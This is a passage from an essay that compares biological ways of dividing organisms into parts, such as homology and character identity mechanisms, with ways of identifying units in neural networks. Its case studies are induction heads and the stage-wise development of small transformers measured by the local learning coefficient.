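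The same requirement was a problem for the bracket study of Pythia-1B, because its two measurements agreed mainly on changes that many components shared. A head that changes only when half the network changes with it fails this requirement, as the chin does.

### Functional, descriptive and developmental divisions

In *Character individuation*, DiFrisco (2025) distinguishes functional, descriptive and developmental ways of dividing an organism into parts, and argues that they suit different scientific purposes. The chin illustrates part of this. The inverted T is a good description for telling whether a fossil belongs to *Homo sapiens*, because it fits all members of the species and no one else. It is a poor description for tracing gradual change over millions of years, because it is either present or absent. A continuous measurement such as the angle is more useful for that purpose.

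Functional divisions suit the study of natural selection, since selection can act on a feature only through its effect on survival and reproduction. But they produce far too many parts. *Adaptationism and Trait Individuation* (DiFrisco and Ramsey, 2023) describes a 1992 experiment in which a biologist selected flies for the shape of one seemingly arbitrary patch of the wing, less than 0.2 millimetres across. The patch changed shape, and most of the change stayed within it. If everything that selection could alter in this way is a part, then a wing contains indefinitely many parts, some nested inside others and some overlapping.

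Developmental divisions suit questions about what can vary in an organism and what can vary separately. They exclude many arbitrary patches, because a patch counts as a part only if it has some developmental mechanism of its own. Yet DiFrisco and Ramsey doubt that even these divisions give a definite number of parts for a whole organism. The most fully worked out of them covers body parts such as organs, but not their properties, such as the angle of a jaw.

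Dividing an organism by function often gives different parts from dividing it by development, and DiFrisco looks for the reason in evolution. *Character individuation in development and evolution*, a description of his research on researchportal.be, treats the development of organisms and their interaction with the environment as two processes, each with its own natural units. There is no general reason for the two sets of units to match, since selection acts on effects, whatever produces them. It can reshape a patch of wing that no biologist would have called an organ, and it can produce a chin by favouring only smaller teeth.

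Gradient descent also responds only to effects, specifically those on the loss, so the three kinds of division can produce different units in a network as well. Circuits that researchers find by choosing a task are functional units. Heads and neurons are descriptive units, which an engineer can list before training begins. A group of weights that changes together during a stage of training would be a developmental unit, and experiments would be needed to determine whether it matches either of the other kinds.

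### What keeps producing an organ

De Beer's examples seem to rule out a developmental criterion, because almost any step in the making of an organ can change while the organ stays the same. The biologist Günter Wagner, together with DiFrisco and others, has tried to defend a weaker version of the idea. They propose that an organ gets its identity from one mechanism in the middle of its development, which they call a character identity mechanism, and that the steps before and after it can vary.

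An organ's development begins with signals that give cells information about their position in the embryo and start the process. These signals can change in evolution, and the replacement of one inducing signal by another in the nematode vulva may be an example. The signals activate the identity mechanism, a set of interacting parts that commits the cells to becoming a particular organ. The mechanism then switches on the genes that give the organ its size, shape and other features. These genes can change too, which is why a bat's forelimb can become a wing and a whale's a flipper while both remain forelimbs.

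Evolution has to preserve the mechanism's role and enough of its organisation for biologists to recognise it in different species. The mechanism's parts must depend on one another and work as a whole. It must also be the only thing in the embryo that can do its work. Disrupting it should therefore tend to remove the organ, whereas disrupting a later step should leave a recognisable organ with an altered form. Experimenters can use this difference to distinguish an organ's identity from its condition.

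In DiFrisco and Ramsey's summary of the proposal, the mechanism differs at each level of the body. A cell type, such as a muscle cell, depends on a group of proteins inside the cell that control which genes are active. A tissue depends on the signals its cells exchange and on the material between them. An organ depends on a network of signalling pathways that coordinates many cells. The difference makes sense because a single cell can maintain its identity by itself, whereas the many cells of a tissue or organ must act together.

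The proposal remains largely a hypothesis because, as DiFrisco and Ramsey acknowledge, biologists have not worked out the detailed mechanism for most characters. *Spatially and Temporally Distributed Complexity* (2022) warns against assuming that a distinct organ must have a distinct module that makes it. Biologists have to establish the organisation of the body and the organisation of the genes that build it independently. *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* (2021) adds that one network of genes, with the same components and connections, may do different things in different places in the embryo. Two organs could therefore differ even if no component is unique to either.

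Still, the proposal improves on the older criteria because it identifies an organ by what keeps producing it as a distinct part, rather than by how it first arose. This resolves, in principle, the problem of Spemann's regenerated lens, which comes from different tissue than the original but can be the same organ if the same mechanism makes it a lens. *Reframing research on evolutionary novelty and co-option* argues that the model is also more precise than "deep homology" in describing cases where evolution reuses old machinery for a new purpose.

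The new question is harder to ask about a network. Every generation of animals builds its organs again, so an experimenter can interfere with the mechanism while it is at work in living embryos. After training, a network's weights stay fixed, and no process in it rebuilds or maintains an attention head.

During training, a structure survives thousands of further updates because it continues to reduce the loss on the training data, or at least because nothing pushes the weights elsewhere. An experimenter could remove the examples on which it reduces the loss and see whether it decays. They could also erase a head's weights partway through a run, continue training, and see whether the same function returns and where. If it returned in another head, that would be analogous to Spemann's lens. Neither experiment depends on a sudden change in the loss, so a structure could pass both even if it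 formed gradually, or fail even if it formed in a conspicuous stage.

### Homology before function

Many philosophers consider development irrelevant to classifying organs, because they classify organs by function. On this view, a heart is an organ whose function is to pump blood. Karen Neander, the view's best-known defender, takes an organ's function to be the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past. This definition has the advantage of covering defective organs. A malformed heart that cannot pump is still a heart, because hearts were selected for pumping.

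Paul Griffiths, a philosopher of biology, argues that this gets the order wrong. To say that the heart was selected for pumping, a biologist must find that pumping by ancestral hearts helped those animals survive. But the biologist must first identify which of the ancestors' organs the present heart descends from, whatever those organs did at the time. This means sorting organs by homology before assigning them functions. The malformed heart is also homologous to working hearts whether or not it pumps, so it is no longer special evidence for Neander's view.

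Griffiths's argument also explains why biologists find homology so useful. They can predict more about two parts from knowing that they are homologous than from knowing that they do the same job. Organs that merely share a function, such as the wings of birds and flies, tend to be alike only in what the function requires, whereas homologous organs share many features that no function explains, such as the arrangement of bones in a wing and a flipper.

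*Note on the Individuation of Biological Traits* (Capraru, 2018) describes a related dispute over whether the theory of selected functions is circular. The philosopher Bence Nanay objected that the theory explains a trait's function by the history of that type of trait, but also uses function to define the type. Griffiths's remedy is to identify the history without using functions. Neander and Alex Rosenberg similarly appeal to lineages on which selection acts, but Nanay disputes that anyone can individuate those lineages.

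*Individuating Cognitive Characters* (2024) extends the approach from anatomy to mental abilities, which are closer to what a network has. One of its examples is the praying mantis's ability to judge depth by comparing the views from its two eyes. People tend to define such abilities by the form they take in humans. Treating them instead as characters in the biologist's sense means using their evolutionary history to help decide which abilities belong together.

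Griffiths's argument transfers to networks only in part. A researcher who says that a head is *for* copying names, meaning that training preserved it because it copied names, has to trace the head back through the checkpoints and so must know which earlier weights it came from. *Why might animals remember?* notes that some parts may acquire functions of this historical kind through learning rather than evolution. It distinguishes them from causal-role functions, which are what a part currently contributes to the system it belongs to. Ablation and patching reveal causal-role functions, which a researcher can establish from the final checkpoint alone.

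### Copied weights

Suppose someone copies a trained network's weights into an untrained network with the same architecture. Both networks then perform the same operations on any input and give the same output, and every ablation has the same effect in both. If a group of heads in the original closes brackets, the corresponding heads in the copy do too. The copy has never been through a training stage, so going through one cannot be what makes those heads a computational unit.

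A defender might answer that the copy inherits the original's history, as a reprinted book still has its author. That is reasonable for a copied file, but the argument doesn't depend on copying. A random number generator could in principle produce the same weights by accident. This will never happen in practice, but the resulting network would close brackets just as well and would have no training history, direct or inherited.

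A better defence of historical categories is that biology uses many of them, and duplicates with a different history do not discredit them. *A Phenomenological and Dynamic View of Homology* (Suzuki and Tanaka, 2017) discusses the view that homologous organs are parts of one historical individual, a lineage, much as a nose and a tail are parts of one dog. On this view, organs must be connected by descent to be homologous. If a perfect double of a bat's wing turned up on a planet with a separate history of life, it would not be homologous to any wing on Earth. Biologists still treat homology as real, but as a relation between an organ and its past, which examining the organ alone should not be expected to reveal.

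The defence succeeds, but it defends a category other than the computational unit. Homology is about which earlier part a part came from, whereas the duplicate shows that whether something is a unit depends on the network's current weights and inputs. A researcher may have good reasons to want both categories. Someone who asks why a useless neuron is there, or whether a head at the end of training is the one that formed near the beginning, is asking about history, and for that purpose the accidental duplicate is different.

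History alone may not be enough to divide an organism into parts. Assis and Brigandt object to individuating characters only by their independence in evolutionary history, and ask for independence in development, structure and function as well. They argue that biologists can observe structure and development but have to infer ancestry, so a purely historical criterion gives them too little evidence. Researchers who study neural networks can observe training history directly through checkpoints, but they also have the complete weights, so they can test a proposed unit by intervention without consulting its history.

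The copied-weights argument therefore refutes the constitutive claim for computational units. It does not refute the weaker claims, because it concerns what a unit is, not what counts as evidence for one. Training history could still be evidence, just as a patient's history helps doctors diagnose a disease even though the disease consists in the present state of the body.

### Shared descent and separate seeds

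People who study networks often say that "the same" head or circuit appears in different models, and a biologist would ask which kind of sameness they mean. If the models were trained from different seeds, their heads are alike because similar data, architecture and training procedures led to the same result twice, not because the heads descend from a common earlier head. Biologists call this convergence, as when birds and bats each evolved wings.

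Separate runs could be said to share a line of descent, since engineers copied the architecture and training code from one source. This differs from the descent of bat and whale forelimbs because the common ancestor of bats and whales already had a forelimb, while the training code contains no attention head that copies names. The shared architecture and code provide conditions under which such a head tends to form, but it has to form separately in each run.

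Serial homology, the correspondence between repeated parts of a single body, is a closer comparison than either. The arm and the leg, for example, each have one long bone, then two, then a set of small bones ending in fingers or toes. Suzuki and Tanaka recount how the zoologist E. Ray Lankester, a follower of Darwin, refused to count this as real sameness because arms and legs do not descend from one ancestral limb. They think he gave up something useful, and prefer to regard homologous organs as "persistently reproducible modules". An attention head that forms again with every random seed fits that phrase quite well. The heads from different training runs share no ancestor, but something about the data and the architecture reliably produces them.

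Two models fine-tuned from the same original share descent in the full sense, because engineers make each one by copying the original's weights and training the copy further on new data, for example to answer medical questions. The third head in the fifth layer of one model corresponds to the third head in the fifth layer of the other, even if one of them now has a different function, which is close to Owen's definition of a homologous organ. Models trained from different random seeds have no such correspondence. The order of the heads within a layer doesn't affect what a network computes, so a function found in the third head after one training run may be in the seventh after another.

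Agreement between models trained from separate seeds is much better evidence that the data and architecture favour a structure than agreement between fine-tuned copies of one model, which may show only that they all inherited it. Let *q* be the probability that a run develops some structure by luck, when nothing in the task favours it. The probability that *n* separate seeds all develop it by luck is *q*ⁿ. For *n* fine-tuned copies of one model it is about *q*, provided that fine-tuning preserves the structure, because the structure had to arise by luck only once. If *q* is one in ten and there are five models, the probability is one in 100,000 for separate seeds and about one in ten for fine-tuned copies.

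Two models trained separately from the same checkpoint can show both shared descent and convergence. Structure that formed before the split is shared by descent. Similar structure that forms afterwards is convergent, although it develops from the same inherited weights. Researchers can vary when the split happens to find out when a head's role becomes settled. If the same head takes on a role in both models only when they split after a certain step, then the weights at that step already made that head likely to take on the role, even if it did not yet perform it.

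## Induction heads and the sudden drop in loss

The induction head did more than any other structure to make the developmental criterion look plausible. It forms during a short period early in training, when the loss of the whole model briefly falls faster. Learning most of the skills that interest researchers, such as arithmetic, would barely show on the loss curve.

### How the circuit completes a pattern

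Suppose a model has read *Ada Byron wrote to Ada* and has to predict the next token. "Byron" is a sensible guess because it followed "Ada" the first time. A model with two attention heads that work together can make this kind of guess even for a name that never occurred in its training data.

An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at earlier positions, gives most weight to the positions whose keys match best, and copies their values to the current position.

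To predict "Byron" after the second "Ada", a head would have to attend to the earlier "Byron". The numbers at that position initially contain no information about "Ada", so there is nothing to match. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the token just before it and adds a copy of that token to the numbers at that position. The numbers at "Byron" then also record that "Ada" preceded it. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from these records and its queries from the current token. The query at the second "Ada" therefore matches the key at "Byron", and the head copies "Byron" to the output, which raises its probability. Because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output, an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this.

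Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and it must raise the probability of whatever token it attends to. This definition does not specify the mechanism. In GPT-2, an early language model, they saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its *position*, and the induction head then attends one place further on. Two differently wired circuits can therefore produce the same kind of head, much as two different signals can start vulval development in nematodes.

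### The phase change in language models

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers; some included MLPs and others had only attention heads. The researchers saved 200 snapshots of each small model. The full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion weights.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tries to explain in-context learning, which it measures as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. Early in training this difference was below 0.15. Within a narrow window it rose to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training in small and large models alike. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gave the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The paper puts the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training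 in general, and at about 1 to 3 billion in the small models.

Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve had a small bump there, the only place where it did not flatten steadily. The researchers also tracked each model's loss on 10,000 individual tokens and found that the overall pattern of improvement changed direction at this point. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

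The most persuasive detail is how the models' predictions changed on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After the change, the models were much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They were worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, and an induction head would predict "Dursley" again.

Something outside the network, such as a scheduled adjustment to training, might have triggered the change. Olsson and colleagues found no adjustment that matched it, and the change also occurred in small models that they trained only on books. But by their description, the learning rate in the small models, which sets the size of each training step, rose until 1.5 billion tokens, so it was still rising during the early part of the window. This probably affected the timing at most, since one-layer models on the same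 schedule did not show the change.

They also intervened on the architecture. If induction heads need two layers only because a key must contain information about the preceding token, then building that information into the keys should remove the need. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes every key with the one before it:

new key at position *j* = *s* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key at *j* − 1),

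where training sets *s* between 0 and 1. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. Barez and colleagues single out this experiment because it intervenes on the formation of induction heads.

Ablation gave the strongest results, but only for small models. In small models with only attention heads, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The table shows how Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence.

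| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) includes no ablations for the full-scale models and only 14 or 15 snapshots of each, and with so few snapshots, two events can easily seem simultaneous. It also describes an alternative that matters a great deal for the developmental criterion, which is that the phase change may be the moment when a model becomes able to use the output of one layer in another. Induction heads would then be one of several mechanisms that this ability makes possible, and a larger model has room for more of the others. *Predicting the Emergence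 of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) notes a later finding that a different kind of head is responsible for most of the learning from worked examples in a prompt.

The function of an induction head is also harder to identify in large models. One head in the 13-billion-weight model meets the definition because it copies random sequences, but it also attends to the corresponding words when a sentence appears in English, French and German. Another head that meets the definition can sort phrases such as "April lion" by type from examples in the text, with about 65% of its attention on examples of the right type. Each head could have several separate functions, or a single function that finds something similar earlier in the text and copies what followed. Literal repetition would then be the simplest case of that single function.

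### Three subcircuits

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) asked why the change is abrupt, using a task simple enough to analyse in detail. The model sees two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, then sees one of them again and has to give its label. The task has 50 characters and five labels. Labels are assigned at random in each sequence, so memorising which label goes with which character doesn't help and the model must use the context.

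The transformer had two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Its accuracy first plateaued at 50%. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so the model had learned to choose one of the two labels in its context, but not which one was correct. Then the loss fell suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%, as heads in the second layer became induction heads. The model also handled characters and pairs of labels that were absent from its training data, which shows that it had learned a general procedure.

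To find out what caused the drop, Singh and colleagues used a technique they call clamping. In a network with a single induction head, they fixed part of the internal activity at chosen values throughout training and let gradient descent learn the rest. By supplying one part of the circuit in finished form, they could see from the loss curve how the remaining parts develop when that part is already in place.

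| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
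| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

They inferred three subcircuits from these curves. Subcircuit A, in the first layer, attends to the previous token and copies it forward. Subcircuit B matches the induction head's queries to the right keys, and subcircuit C copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers had expected A and B to matter, but many had assumed that copying the label was easy to learn.

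A simple calculation shows how smooth growth in three parts can produce a sudden drop. Singh and colleagues use vectors, but single numbers are enough. Let *a*, *b* and *c* stand for the strengths of the three subcircuits, and suppose that the network succeeds only when their product is 1:

loss = ½(1 − *abc*)².

Gradient descent then increases *a* at the rate *bc*(1 − *abc*). If all three start at 0.1, each grows at a rate of about 0.01, so the loss barely changes for a long time. As each one grows, it speeds up the other two, and the loss suddenly falls. If an experimenter clamps *b* and *c* at 1, the rate for *a* becomes 1 − *a*, which starts at 0.9 and decreases as *a* grows, so there is no plateau.

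Singh and colleagues say only that the interaction may explain the phase change. The evidence is most direct for C and nearly as good for B. For A, the evidence is mainly that supplying it makes the drop much shorter. A further experiment supports the division. With more characters, the network learned B more slowly but not C, and with more labels, it learned C much more slowly but not B. Both changes delayed the phase change, so someone who watched only the overall loss could not have told which part had slowed.

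Clamping shows how each of the three subcircuits would develop if the other two were already perfect. In ordinary training they never are, and each subcircuit's growth depends at every step on the state of the other two. Clamping therefore does not show that the three developed independently in the original network.

### Several heads for one job

Without clamping, all eight heads in the second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads. Head 3 formed first and became the strongest. Singh and colleagues switched off one head at a time and found almost no effect, except that accuracy fell by about one percentage point without Head 3. A researcher might conclude from this that the other seven heads do nothing.

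The model still reached about 98% with every second-layer head except Head 3 switched off, and also with only Head 3 switched off. The other seven heads together can therefore replace Head 3, and several of them performed well alone.

The first layer also contains redundant heads. Singh and colleagues identified three previous-token heads, each of which could on its own raise at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads are many-to-many.

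The researchers then retrained the network from the same starting weights eight times, each time keeping a different second-layer head as the only active one in that layer. Every head learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly than the full network. The heads also ranked differently in speed when trained alone. Head 1, the second to form in the full network, was the third slowest alone. Its early formation therefore depended on more than its own starting weights, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the presence of Head 3 helped it.

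### Nineteen numbers, of which three suffice

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, turned a similar task into a mathematical problem. Their network has two attention layers with one head each and a final output layer. It has 28*D*² weights, where *D* is how many numbers represent each item, so *D* = 64 gives 114,688.

Muşat and colleagues proved that training can move these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of the network. The proof relies on symmetry. If the data look the same after any rotation, the average gradient of the loss must have the same symmetry, and very few arrangements of the weights have this property. A network that starts inside this small set never leaves it, so 19 numbers, which they call pseudo-parameters, describe its entire training.

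Only three of the 19 numbers became large in Muşat and colleagues' experiments, and those three make up an induction circuit. α makes each label attend to the item before it, β makes the final item attend to the right label, and γ sends that label to the output. The three correspond closely to Singh and colleagues' subcircuits A, B and C. When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 at zero, the three developed in almost the same way and slightly faster, so the circuit doesn't need anything else in this network to form.

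They also proved that, when the other 16 are absent, the three always emerge in the order γ, β, α, where "emerging" means passing one half. With *N* pairs in the context, γ takes a time proportional to *N*, while β and α take times proportional to *N*². An untrained attention layer returns the average of everything in the context. This average contains a little of the right label, so sending it to the output reduces the loss, and γ grows first. Once γ has grown, attending to the right label reduces the loss further, so β grows on the weak signal that the untrained first layer supplies. This gives the first layer a large gradient and α grows quickly, so the first layer forms last even though it acts first when the network runs.

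The proofs assume a simplified architecture, weights that start at exactly zero, and training on the average over all possible data, none of which holds for a real language model. But the early growth of γ may explain the plateau in Singh and colleagues' experiment, where the model also learned to use the labels in the context before it could pick the correct one.

### What sets the time of the change

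Aoyama and colleagues trained small language models with different settings and found that two of them predict when induction heads form. With *B* sequences in each training batch and *C* tokens in each sequence, the number of updates before they start to form is approximately

574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62).

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives a predicted time of about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. When fewer passages contained repeated pairs of tokens, induction heads began to form at about the same time but grew more slowly and ended up weaker. The training settings can therefore be used to predict when the phase change will happen, but not where in the network.

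In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) asked which training examples are responsible for induction heads. For Pythia models of 14 to 160 million weights, they estimated how much each example contributed to a particular head, then retrained the models with the most influential examples removed or repeated. These examples made up at most a tenth of the total, and many consisted of repetitive code or markup. Removing them delayed the formation of induction heads and repeating them sped it up, while removing or repeating random examples had little effect. The models' in-context learning changed along with the heads.

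The induction heads formed abruptly, but the influential examples were spread evenly over the training data. Examples from well before or after that period worked just as well when the researchers moved them into the period when the heads formed. So the abrupt change did not coincide with a burst of special data. This is what one would expect if the abruptness comes from how the parts of the circuit interact.

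Abrupt changes in attention heads can also involve attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked both induction heads and sinks. In OLMo 1B, an open language model, induction heads were present after 23 billion tokens. The share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7% to 70% much later, between checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. In a related model with a different architecture, trained on the same data, the share rose gradually. The checkpoints are too far apart to show how sudden the jump in OLMo 1B was, but it is at least as conspicuous as the formation of the induction heads and involves most of the heads in the model.

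### One unit, three or eleven

The phase change doesn't show which weights belong to the circuit. Olsson and colleagues found the induction heads by scoring every head on repeated random tokens, and the same scores would have found them in the finished model. The smeared-key models are a stronger objection, because a one-layer model of this kind goes through the phase change without any previous-token head. The stage therefore doesn't even determine what kinds of component took part. Muşat and colleagues' network is the best case for the criterion. Three numbers grow while 16 stay small, so anyone watching them could identify the circuit, but a language model has no such short list of numbers to watch.

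Even the behavioural score can miss a component. In OLMoE, another open model, Xu found a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token and did not score as an induction head at any checkpoint. Switching it off reduced accuracy on an induction task by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about half a point for random heads in the same layer. The model's accuracy was only 4 to 5% to begin with, so switching off this one head removed most of it.

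The number of units is just as unclear. A single abrupt change in Singh and colleagues' network produced what could be counted as one circuit, three subcircuits, or eleven heads (eight induction heads and three previous-token heads). Later work on a two-layer language model divides the corresponding period into two stages, LM3 and LM4, so the number of stages is not fixed either.

By the test of variational independence, which Meneganzin and colleagues apply to the chin, the circuit should be split by step, with the heads that perform the same step grouped together. Nobody would have found this division by looking at the drop in loss. The matching and copying subcircuits respond to different changes in the data, which is a reason to count them separately. Individual induction heads do not seem to be independent in this way. Chen and colleagues found that the examples that influence one induction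 head also influence the others, about ten times as strongly as they influence other kinds of head. However, the findings about subcircuits and about individual heads come from very different networks.

A defender of the criterion can reply that the whole circuit is the unit, because only the combination of subcircuits lowers the loss. Each subcircuit grows slowly until the others make it useful. The circuit then resembles the character identity mechanism that Wagner and others propose for organs, a mechanism whose parts must depend on one another and work as a whole. I think this is the best reply. It also explains why one stage should cover several components.

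The reply is not quite accurate. In Muşat and colleagues' network, γ lowers the loss before α and β have emerged. The reply also leaves open how many circuits there are. Head 3 lowers the loss without the other induction heads, and they lower it without Head 3, so the network could contain one circuit with spare parts or several that overlap. More seriously, the reply defines the unit by what the combination does. A researcher can check what it does in the finished model, and a circuit that formed gradually would meet the definition equally well. The abrupt change is then useful evidence that several parts depend on one another, but their joint function makes them one unit.

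The circuit's function persists well. In-context learning stayed at its new level in all the models with more than one layer, and in the small attention-only models the induction heads still accounted for almost all of it at the end of training. The individual heads are less stable. In the three models that Xu studied, one group of heads was the first to pass the test for induction and another made up the final set. Of all the heads that were in either group, only about a third were in both.

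Interventions also give more support to treating the function as a unit than to treating each head as one. In Singh and colleagues' single-head runs, the network could learn the task without Head 3, because any of the other seven heads can take over. Like Spemann's lens, the structure forms again from a different source. Chen and colleagues' deletions only delayed the induction heads, which eventually became about as strong as usual. Aoyama and colleagues prevented them from forming by training on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, but this also deprived the model of everything else it could have learned from longer passages. Adding repetitive examples had the most selective effect. It made induction heads form sooner, with no measurable loss in Chen and colleagues' tests of general prediction and factual recall.

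## Stages and head types in a two-layer language model

Most structures show up less clearly in the loss than induction heads do. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient (LLC) rather than the loss. The LLC measures how freely the weights can vary without making the predictions worse. They then searched each stage for a change in the model, so their results could include stages that produced no unit.

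### Counting the weights that matter

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded. The theory covers models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

Take a set of weights at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. This volume shrinks as ε does, and the LLC, written λ, is the rate at which it shrinks:

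λ = −log₂ [*V*(ε/2) / *V*(ε)], in the limit as ε goes to zero.

The volume *V*(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a slowly varying factor. Halving ε therefore leaves about a quarter of the volume if λ is 2 and about a thousandth if λ is 10.

For example, if a model has a single weight *w* and its loss is *w*², the weights with a loss below ε run from −√ε to √ε. The length of that range is proportional to ε^½, so λ is ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, the length is proportional to ε^¼ and λ is ¼. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. With two weights and a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴, the contributions add up to ¾. A steeper valley, such as 100*w*², still gives ½, because steepness changes the volume by a constant factor without changing the exponent. The LLC is therefore closer to a count of the weights that affect the loss than to a measure of how sharp the valley is.

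Nobody can compute this volume for a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate λ with a random walk. Starting from a checkpoint, they take many small steps, each of which combines the slope of the loss, some random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = *n*β × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint),

where *n* is the number of examples and β sets how strongly the loss restrains the walk. If many weights can vary freely, the noise moves them without raising the loss, and the estimate is low. For one weight with a loss of *w*², the average excess loss is 1/(2*n*β) when the pull is weak, so the formula gives ½, as it should. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 walks of 200 steps at each checkpoint.

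### Why a better solution can arrive suddenly

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian inference, which does not settle on one set of weights. It gives every set a probability that depends on how well those weights predict the *n* examples available so far. Weights with an average loss of *L* predict the examples with probability *e*^(−*nL*). Within a region around a minimum, only weights whose loss is within roughly 1/*n* of the lowest value contribute much, and their volume is proportional to *n*^(−λ). Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy:

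free energy ≈ *n* × loss + λ × log *n*.

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 2, while an accurate solution has a loss of 0.45 and an LLC of 10. Relative to the simple solution, the accurate solution's free energy falls by 0.05 with each example because of its lower loss, but is 8 log *n* higher because of its LLC. The two free energies are equal when 0.05*n* = 8 log *n*, near *n* = 1,124. After 1,000 examples the simple solution is about 190 times as probable as the accurate one, and after 1,250 the accurate solution is about 230 times as probable as the simple one. The preferred solution therefore switches over a short interval, even though the data arrive steadily.

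Hoogland and colleagues used this as a guide to real training. If a network moves from the neighbourhood of one solution to that of another, its LLC should change and then briefly level off. They therefore treated plateaus in the LLC curve as the boundaries between stages.

### Five stages of a small language model

Their language model was a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. It had about 3 million weights, and they trained it for 50,000 steps on roughly 5 billion tokens. The LLC curve divided this run into five stages.

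| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use the positions of tokens and to predict common sequences of three or four |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthened, and the LLC of the whole model fell |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning appeared |
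| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The evidence for the early stages is fairly direct. Around the end of LM1, the model's predictions came closest to the frequencies of token pairs in the training text, within 0.3 of the lowest loss achievable from the current token alone. Removing the model's positional information made almost no difference before step 900 and a growing difference afterwards. The learning rate was constant, unlike in the small models of Olsson and colleagues, so a scheduled change in it cannot explain the stage boundaries.

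The induction circuit developed over three stages, LM2 to LM4. Its previous-token heads strengthened through LM3 and LM4, and its induction heads formed in LM4. Hoogland and colleagues traced its beginnings to LM2 by measuring composition, which is how much a later head uses an earlier head's output to compute its keys. Composition between the circuit's future members began to rise in that stage, before the circuit had any measurable effect on the model's behaviour. To see this, the researchers had to know which heads the circuit would eventually contain and trace them backwards. The LLC of the whole model is one number per checkpoint, so it can't be used to pick out those heads.

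A defender of the developmental criterion could reply that LM3 and LM4 mark two smaller units, the previous-token step and the matching and copying steps. This division agrees fairly well with the subcircuits Singh and colleagues found by clamping. But the previous-token heads kept strengthening in LM4, and neither stage includes the groundwork in LM2.

LM5, by contrast, takes up two-thirds of training, but Hoogland and colleagues identified no structure that forms in it. In three of five seeds the LLC curve divided the stage further, but they drew no conclusions from this because the estimates are noisy late in training. They may have missed something, since they looked only for changes that their chosen measures could detect, but no unit is yet known to correspond to this stage.

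The number of stages can also differ when the behaviour does not. A one-layer model trained in the same way also best matched the token pairs at step 900 and began to use positions at the same time. Step 900 is the first stage boundary in the two-layer model but the second in the one-layer model, because the one-layer model's LLC fell between steps 400 and 900. The researchers did not closely investigate why it fell.

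### Stages in which weights collapse

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 52,000 parameters on a regression task. Each input is four numbers, and its output is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The weights are hidden and differ between sequences. The model is given up to eight inputs with their outputs and predicts the output for a new input. Training lasted 500,000 steps, and they again identified five stages using the LLC.

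In LR1, which lasted about 1,000 steps, the model learned to predict zero, the best guess without using the examples. In LR2, which lasted until step 40,000, it learned to infer the hidden rule from the examples. LR2 contains more than one development, since the model's use of the later examples stopped improving at around step 23,000 while its use of the first few continued to improve.

The LLC then fell sharply through LR3 and LR4, which together lasted until step 320,000. The most visible change in these stages was a collapse of weights in layer normalisation, an operation that rescales the numbers passing through the network and has one adjustable weight for each of them. In the layer normalisation just before the output, many of these weights shrank to zero, so only a handful of the 64 rescaled numbers still contributed to the model's answer. Once such a weight is zero, some of the weights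 it multiplies can take any value without affecting the output, and each weight freed in this way lowers the LLC by ½.

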